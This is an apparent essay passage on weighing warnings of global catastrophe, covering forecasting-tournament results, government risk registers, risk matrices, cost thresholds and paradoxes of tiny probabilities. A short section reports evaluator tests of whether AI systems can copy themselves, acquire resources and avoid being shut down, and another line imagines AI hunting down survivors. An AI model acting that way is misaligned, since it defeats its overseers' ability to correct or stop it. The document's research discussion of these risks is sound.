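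The reviewer objects that Steel's approach could count the same danger two or three times. Scientists would accept weaker evidence of harm because mistakes could do serious harm, governments would prefer precautionary rules for the same reason, and regulators would choose a precautionary rule for each technology. He also complains that Steel leaves "catastrophic" vague and uses "irreversible" for damage that merely takes a long time to repair.

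Steel's main conclusion survives these objections because it only rules out waiting for proof as a general policy, without implying that any particular warning is true. The historical evidence for it consists mostly of harms to health and the environment that built up over years, so applying it to a sudden global catastrophe requires a further inference.

### Warnings of global catastrophe

Few past warnings concerned global catastrophe. The best-known of these have quite different histories, though people often group them together as false alarms.

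Some people feared that new particle colliders would destroy the Earth. Physicists rejected this fear because particles from space already strike the Earth at least as hard, and they ran the colliders as planned. Precautions therefore cannot explain why no disaster followed, and as far as anyone can tell, the danger was never real.

*Recombinant DNA.* In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape and spread among people. The following year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated danger, including the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. No epidemic followed, and governments gradually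 relaxed the rules.

Nobody has built the kind of self-replicating nanomachine feared in the "grey goo" scenario, so the warning has not been tested. The absence of a disaster so far does not show that the warning was a false alarm.

Recombinant DNA is the hardest to classify, because the absence of an epidemic could mean either that the experiments were harmless or that the safeguards worked. Suppose that someone thought it equally likely that the danger was real or imaginary. Suppose also that, if it was real, an epidemic had a 90% chance of occurring without safeguards and a 10% chance with them. When no epidemic follows, her probability that the danger was real should change as follows:

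- *Without safeguards:* 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%
- *With safeguards:* 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

A good outcome after effective safeguards is almost no evidence about whether the safeguards were necessary. The better people respond to warnings, the less they can learn from the results, and the easier it is for others to call the warnings hysterical.

Evidence can sometimes show whether a precaution prevented harm or caused it. Scientists can tell that ozone depletion was a real danger that governments reduced, because they understood the chemistry and had measured the thinning before most of the harmful chemicals went out of use. In 1976 doctors could link the swine flu vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome because the syndrome was much less common among the majority of Americans who had not been vaccinated. No such comparison is possible for a global hazard, because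 we can't observe a world in which people ignored the warning.

Biologists got round this with recombinant DNA partly by loosening the safeguards in stages. Each stage that passed without harm was evidence that the experiments it covered had been safe all along. This is good reason to think most of the original fears were mistaken, but the evidence doesn't cover the most dangerous experiments, which laboratories still carry out under strict containment.

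Nobody will ever be able to cite a warning of human extinction that came true, so every past warning that people can examine must be false, averted or still untested. The long run of failed predictions is therefore the same evidence as humanity's survival, and its weight is disputed for the same reasons. Someone who has already lowered an estimate of extinction risk because humanity has survived should not lower it again because those predictions failed.

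## How forecasters and governments rank hazards

Base rates, features and past warnings leave a wide range of defensible estimates for any single technology, but anyone with a budget still has to rank hazards. Researchers have tried to do this by collecting probability estimates from many people and rewarding good judgment. Governments usually score each hazard for likelihood and impact and plot the scores on a chart.

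### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough collection of such probabilities comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted to bring together two groups with different grounds for predicting humanity's future. The 80 experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or dangers to humanity in general. The 89 *superforecasters* had track records of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two.

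Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another before making their final forecasts. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The organisers could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize, and forecasters would not want to wait until 2100 to be paid for predicting survival. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the best guessers earned the most. The idea is that people who think hard about the same evidence will end up near the truth, so thinking hard is also the best way to predict the others' answers. AI as Normal Technology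 doubts that this works for AI. If there is little evidence to find, thinking harder brings nobody closer to the truth, and participants in a later tournament could start from the published medians of this one.

Three write-ups give the median probabilities by 2100. Rose Hadshar covers AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* covers nuclear weapons, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers pathogens. The experts in each row specialize in that hazard.

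| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The pathogen figures are the weakest. The organisers feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about these outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament. Seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

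### Whether the groups agree on the order

The experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates are both highest for AI and lowest for natural pathogens, though the experts' figures are about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. For catastrophe, the two groups' estimates rank AI and nuclear risk differently. The AI experts' figure is higher than the nuclear experts', while superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

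The superforecasters ranked AI higher for extinction than for catastrophe because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast roughly estimates that likelihood, at about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. Some participants pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and that people in the Arctic or on remote islands would be unlikely targets. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI ranked higher because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

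The same forecasters also rank hazards differently depending on how far ahead they look, so a government planning for the next decade would get a different order from one planning for the century. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and AI 0.01%, and they thought nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by then. They thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2050 (0.03% against 0.01%), but still less likely to cause a catastrophe (0.73% against 1.83%).

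Each row of the experts' ranking in the table comes from different people, so nobody in the tournament held that ranking. This matters most for engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, where the table compares seven biorisk experts with thirteen nuclear experts. The biorisk experts' median extinction risk for all pathogens was 1.01%, well above the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons, although Williams writes that every group considered biological threats the least likely of the three man-made dangers to cause extinction. Specialists may also give higher risk estimates for the hazards they study. Experts from other fields put nuclear extinction at 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure, although generalists who study threats to humanity went up to 0.7%.

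Participants also divided up imaginary resources: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on preventing catastrophe. Both groups gave AI risk the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests they thought AI risk was underfunded at current spending but nuclear risk deserved more in total. Someone can therefore think nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe and still want additional money to go to AI risk.

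Another reason not to read the table as a list of priorities is that participants gave overall probabilities, so each figure includes a guess about what governments will do. A hazard can have a low probability because people are being careful with it. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology gives the example of an asteroid. If we are sure that we would deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance that one will wipe us out is close to zero, but only if we actually deflect it.

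### Why neither side persuaded the other

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the groups closer to agreement, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

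The two groups' forecasts were closer for hazards with a historical record. Teams that looked at past epidemics found rates implying a 20–24% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. Both groups lowered this estimate because of modern medicine, the biorisk experts to about 8% and the superforecasters to about 4%.

The sample may explain part of the gap on AI. A commenter on the announcement quotes the tournament report as finding that 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting on effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He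 also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

The institute then ran a smaller study on AI alone. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the question. At the end, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their probabilities of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly change would come. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and people to adapt, both to AI and more generally.

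The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best candidates was a finding by an independent evaluator that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The replication tests at AISI and Palisade are early evidence on this, though in simplified conditions. But the participants expected even the best candidates to reduce the disagreement only slightly.

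### What the first results say about trusting either group

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared those answers with the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

They made different mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students:

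| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, but still not well. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

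The four AI results probably favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 3. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a factor of about 65, but that treats the results as independent, when all four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved quickly. They are also evidence only about who understood the pace of AI, which is one part of the dispute. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. That was more than four times their unconditional estimate in the same sample (0.225%), but still below the experts' 6% for the same question.

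Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, suggests the opposite. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction through AI, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar advises caution because the superforecasters' better scores came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

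The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about risk by 2100. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially. But individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. That rule will keep doing well until the first catastrophe, so comparing forecasters with it does little to show who is right about extinction. These results give no good reason to defer to either group, and some reason to average their forecasts.

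In 2025 the institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most had not expected AI to do this before 2030, but tests suggested that a model already had. AI and engineered pathogens are therefore overlapping hazards, since AI could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a pathogen.

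*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when the institute's 2026 panel expected AI to outperform skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The two groups now roughly agree on timing and disagree more about what happens afterwards.

### What a track record cannot reveal

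Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that even a long track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to an event with a true probability of one in a million.

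Under the *logarithmic rule*, a forecaster's score for each event is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. F and G differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below ε, where F's expected advantage is roughly proportional to ε. Averaged across all events, F's advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event.

Luck affects scores far more than F's advantage does. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so after *N* forecasts luck shifts a forecaster's average score by about √(0.1/*N*). This shift becomes small compared with F's advantage only after on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. The Brier rule, which scores people by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, needs about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

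These numbers assume that F and G predict different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives roughly 110,000 questions, only about 1,100 of them on events with a probability below 1%. A tournament of only rare events would be long, but it could conceivably expose G's error. We still could not infer from it whether her 1% for extinction through AI was too high, unless skill at predicting floods and coups carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that it does.

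They add that the logarithmic rule penalizes overestimating a small probability much less than underestimating it. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her expected score is best if she reports the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure.

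### Levels and order

The scoring argument is a strong reason to distrust the *levels*, and so is a finding about the public. According to a comment on the announcement, people's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when researchers asked for odds rather than percentages. Nobody seems to have checked how large this effect is among experts.

The ranking of hazards is less sensitive to these errors than the probabilities are. If superforecasters exaggerated every hazard's probability tenfold, the ranking would stay the same. Something like this may be happening, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A floor like G's is a bigger problem, because she would give AI, asteroids and grey goo 1% each and so could not rank them. The tournament's medians go down to thousandths of a percent, so they have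 no floor that high.

A bias that affects one hazard more than others could reverse the order. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such a bias for AI. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work with others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can become a sign of commitment. Superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction, and this order would reverse if they had exaggerated the risk from AI about five times as much as the risk from nuclear weapons. A factor of five is small for estimates of this kind. In the tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts' estimates (12%) was at least 100 times the lower quartile of superforecasters' estimates.

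The bias could also run the other way, since both groups underestimated AI's progress. It seems fair to place AI near the top of any list of possible causes of extinction this century, though its exact rank relative to nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens is open. This is a much weaker claim than saying the risk is 3%, but it's enough for deciding what to examine first. It doesn't settle whether any of these probabilities is high enough to justify costly action.

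### How governments place AI

The British government publishes a *National Risk Register*, most recently revised in 2025 as far as its well-known editions go, that covers dozens of emergencies from floods to terrorist attacks. For each, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version that remains plausible after they discard highly unlikely variations. They then score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood, within two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else:

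| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

A second score rates impact from "minor" to "catastrophic", combining deaths, economic costs, damage to essential services and other effects. A pandemic gets a 4 for likelihood and the top score for impact, based on a scenario with up to 840,000 British deaths.

AI is not on this chart. Officials classify it as a *chronic* risk, one that wears down the economy, society or security over time, and they described it with other such risks in a separate analysis in 2025. Its absence does not mean that they ranked it low. The method could hardly rank extinction anyway, because it looks at most five years ahead and officials drop the least likely versions of each scenario before they score it.

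The United States comes closer to comparing hazards directly. In 2022 Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risks, and Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, wrote one for the Department of Homeland Security. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. Willis and colleagues judged the risks from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to be roughly constant, and thought that human activity was driving the others.

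Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often eruptions and asteroid impacts occur. The RAND researchers had no comparable frequencies for AI, and they treated it largely as something that could make other dangers worse, for instance by helping people produce pathogens or by destabilising nuclear deterrence. AI therefore has some priority as one of the six hazards on the American list, but it has no agreed rank among them.

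### How a matrix can get the order wrong

A chart like the British one is called a *risk matrix*. Governments and companies like matrices because they are easy to read, and because scoring a hazard from 1 to 5 involves less false precision than giving it a probability of 0.38%. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order even when every score is correct.

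A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order partly because each band covers a wide range. Suppose a matrix uses the British likelihood bands and has a single impact band for events that kill between 200 and 1,000 people. Hazard A has a 6% chance of killing 210 people, and hazard B has a 4.5% chance of killing 900. Their impact scores are equal and A's likelihood score is higher, so A ranks first even though its expected loss is about 13 deaths, compared with about 40 for B.

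Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. Let likelihood and loss both run from 0 to 1, and split each in the middle. A hazard is "low" if it is below 0.5 on both, "high" if it is above 0.5 on both, and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that more harmful events are less likely, so that likelihood equals 0.75 minus loss:

| Loss | Likelihood | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
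| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

A hazard that causes a loss *x* with probability 0.75 − *x* has an expected loss of *x*(0.75 − *x*). This is above 0.125 when *x* is between 0.25 and 0.5, which is the range the matrix rates "low", and below 0.125 for every "medium" hazard. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium hazards in the wrong order. Real hazards don't lie on such a neat line, but larger disasters do tend to be rarer, and that pattern causes the error.

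On a matrix that applied the British likelihood bands to the whole period up to 2100, the superforecasters' figures would give both AI and nuclear weapons a 3 for likelihood and the top score for impact. The two would tie, but their expected losses differ. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of eight billion people, the minimum under the tournament's definition, the expected loss is about 44 million deaths for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons. If such catastrophes kill 30% instead, the figures are about 72 million and 100 million, and the order reverses. The order therefore depends on how many people a typical catastrophe would kill, which a matrix with a single top band for impact does not show.

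## How severity and cost determine which small risks matter

A government deciding which hazards to act on needs to know what each precaution costs and how much of the danger it removes, even if it has already ranked the hazards correctly by expected loss.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that a precaution costing *C* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. The precaution reduces the expected loss by *r* × *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

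*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and removes 10% of the risk of losing $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Then *rL* is $10 trillion, and the threshold is 0.1%. The precaution is worth paying for if someone puts the chance of disaster at 0.5%, which makes the expected benefit $50 billion, but not if they put it at 0.02%, which makes the expected benefit only $2 billion.

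The cost of a precaution includes the benefits it forgoes. If the same precaution delays by a year a technology that would have added 1% to world output, it costs another $1 trillion, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Side benefits lower the threshold. Securing an AI company's files, for instance, also protects it from ordinary thieves. If such benefits cover the full cost of a precaution, it is worth taking however unlikely the harm it guards against.

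A larger loss lowers the threshold. If each of eight billion lives counts as $1 million, the death of everyone is a loss of $8,000 trillion. For precautions that remove 10% of the risk, the thresholds are:

| Full cost of the precaution | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $8,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.00125% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 0.125% |
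| $10 trillion | 100% | 1.25% |

The formula can show when a dispute about probabilities matters. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. If the loss were $100 trillion, both groups should support the two cheaper precautions and reject the most expensive one. Whether the $1 trillion precaution is worthwhile depends on which group is right.

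The other inputs are no easier to establish than the probability. A precaution that removes 1% of the risk instead of 10% needs a probability ten times as high to justify the same cost. The size of the loss is partly a moral judgment. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the field to one group's values.

### Big bang, low bar

The worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price presents this as a safety rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024). He thinks people forget the rule because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as a slogan for it.

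His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It exploded because the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, failed in cold weather. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about one in 100. Over 100 launches, a one in 100,000 risk means a 0.1% chance of losing a shuttle, while a one in 100 risk means a 63% chance. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

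Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, taken from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, and a limit of one in 10 million per model is very different from the same limit per century.

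The aviation standard also leaves out cost. By the formula, removing a one in 10 million chance of an $8,000 trillion loss is worth $800 million. That would pay for a lot of research and monitoring, but it would not justify giving up a technology worth trillions. A danger can therefore be worth investigating at a very low probability, far below the level that would justify restricting the technology.

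Price also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be well as possible heart attack patients, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Similarly, he thinks that setting aside the danger of extinction through AI requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously.

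Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The editorial called the doomsday talk fearmongering and suggested it helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation. Price replies that leading researchers disagree about the danger, that the editors cannot have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty such stakes require, and that people can care about both kinds of risk.

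He is right about dismissal. His argument is weaker as support for restrictions, because a mistaken restriction has victims, just as a mistaken conviction does. AI as Normal Technology therefore does not contradict him by putting the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. Attention is also limited, and the size of a danger does not settle how much attention it should get. This is a better argument for critics of the doomsday talk than the one about motives.

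### Pascal's mugging

A rule that accepts a lower probability as the possible loss grows is open to abuse, because anyone can imagine a bigger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill people if he doesn't get it. The number he threatens to kill is too large to write out in ordinary digits. The threat is absurd, but he can name a vastly larger number by adding a few symbols, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

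In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and offers Blaise Pascal a deal instead. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will reward him by magic at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days for a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet. In the formula, as *L* grows without limit, *C*/(*rL*) falls towards zero and every demand passes.

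Price calls this a reasonable objection and gives two answers. The first is that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and a mugger has no such expertise. This gives little guidance when experts disagree. The second is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction through AI, 0.38%, is about 38 trillion times Pascal's figure. This answer is enough for anyone who accepts such estimates, but not for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the estimates have no sound basis.

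Anyone who gives a strong claim about the far future at least a 1% chance needs to argue for that number. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on the grounds that such claims compete with one another, so most of them must be very improbable. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols endlessly, and he would give it less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom he is criticising, replies that the 1% was only an illustration. His own point was that inconclusive evidence for a high-stakes claim does not make its probability negligible. The two points are compatible, and both seem correct.

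The dispute matters for the formula because the largest values of *L* come from counting everyone who might ever live, and those people will live only if humanity survives for a very long time after the present dangers. If an enormous *L* depends on three doubtful assumptions, someone who gives each a 1% chance, given the others, should divide *L* by a million.

Hansson's test of alternative effects suggests another response to the mugger, who might just as well kill all those people *because* someone paid him. If the two possibilities are equally plausible, they cancel. Yudkowsky worried that they would have to cancel exactly, because with numbers this large, even the smallest remaining difference would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

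### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a cut-off. Kosonen (2022) describes several proposed cut-offs in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually disregard. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768 on similar grounds, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in 2 quadrillion. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction through engineered pathogens, 0.01%, equals Buffon's cut-off. If the estimate had been slightly lower, governments following his rule would have ignored that danger entirely.

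Regulators have a related principle called *de minimis*. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, bases it on the risks people already live with. Humanity has survived natural radiation, so a man-made dose that is small by comparison should be acceptable. This comparison doesn't help with a technology that has no natural counterpart. For accidents, Weinberg suggests a threshold, such as a probability of one in a billion a year, below which society would treat an accident as an act of God when deciding who should pay compensation. He admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary but thinks fruitless arguments would otherwise never end.

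Small probabilities also add up. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. If the bullet has a one in 20,000 chance of hitting each of 15,000 people, then under Buffon's rule, each person should ignore the risk, even though the bullet has a 75% chance of hitting somebody. Similarly, if each of a thousand laboratories has a one in 20,000 chance of releasing a deadly virus in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 5%.

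The result can depend on how finely people describe the outcomes. An AI catastrophe may be well above the probability cut-off, but someone could divide it into 100,000 detailed stories that each fall below it. Kosonen mentions that grouping together all outcomes that are equally good or bad might fix this. Even then, a mugger whose story was just plausible enough to clear the cut-off could demand anything.

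Her lottery example against a closely related rule applies here too. Ticket A pays a fortune for guessing seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose that only A's chance of winning is below the cut-off. A woman who holds B then considers A worthless. But if she learned that five of her numbers were right, A's chance would no longer be tiny, and she would swap B for A. Because she can foresee this, she would pay now to prevent anyone from offering her the swap, even though she could keep B for free by refusing it.

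Another proposal is to limit how much any outcome can count, so that *L* has a maximum. Near the maximum, further deaths hardly matter. In one of Kosonen's examples, a chance of sparing one person a headache outweighs an equal chance of creating a vast number of additional happy lives.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a chance of a hundred years that is 0.1% lower again, and so on. Every trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them he has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer. To avoid this, he must at some point turn down a much larger reward because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements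 adds up to an improvement.

We can set priorities among real hazards without first solving the paradoxes. Most of the probabilities that forecasters gave for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens are above even Buffon's cut-off. The paradoxes matter mainly when someone combines a tiny probability with an astronomical loss, and in those cases it is reasonable to ask for better evidence before acting.

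### The chance that the estimate is wrong

People who want to dismiss a danger may cite a calculation that makes it vanishingly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

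P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

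An allowance of one in a thousand for error is modest. Studies imply that hospital staff, whose mistakes can kill, get about 1–2% of doses wrong. Even physicists working on a dangerous experiment can overlook something important. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

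Ord and colleagues developed this argument using the example of particle colliders. One study had estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that a collider in New York State would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter". If each of the study's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, its reasoning as a whole would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The safety case did fail to allow for survivorship bias in the Earth's record, which Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

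With the same two allowances of one in a thousand, the correction has these effects:

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1% | about 1% |

The first two hazards are almost equal, although their reported risks differ by a factor of 10³¹. A new bicycle or vaccine would also have a small residual risk, because any safety argument can be wrong. The possibility of error alone therefore cannot rank technologies. They differ in P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the reassuring argument fails. For a bicycle this is close to zero, since nobody knows of a way a bicycle could cause a catastrophe. If a virus has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once the argument for its containment fails, its residual risk is one in 10,000,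 a hundred times the figure in the first row.

Ord and colleagues consider the complaint that they would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world. They reply, much as Hansson would, that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

A second, independent safety argument reduces the residual risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the residual risk in the example falls to one in a billion. Allowing for flawed arguments also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument implying a 99% chance of extinction through AI. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, her overall estimate should be about 71%.

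### Bets that stake everything

Some people who want caution about AI borrow an argument from gambling based on the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for deciding how much to bet that the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet once a day on a coin toss, doubling her stake if she wins, and guesses right 75% of the time. If she stakes everything each time, her average wealth after five tosses is about $7,600, but she has a 76% chance of being broke. After 50 tosses, she has less than one chance in a million of having any money left. The average stays high only because she is extremely rich if she wins every toss. Under Kelly's rule, she would stake half her money each time (0.75 − 0.25), which would typically give her several hundred thousand dollars after 50 tosses.

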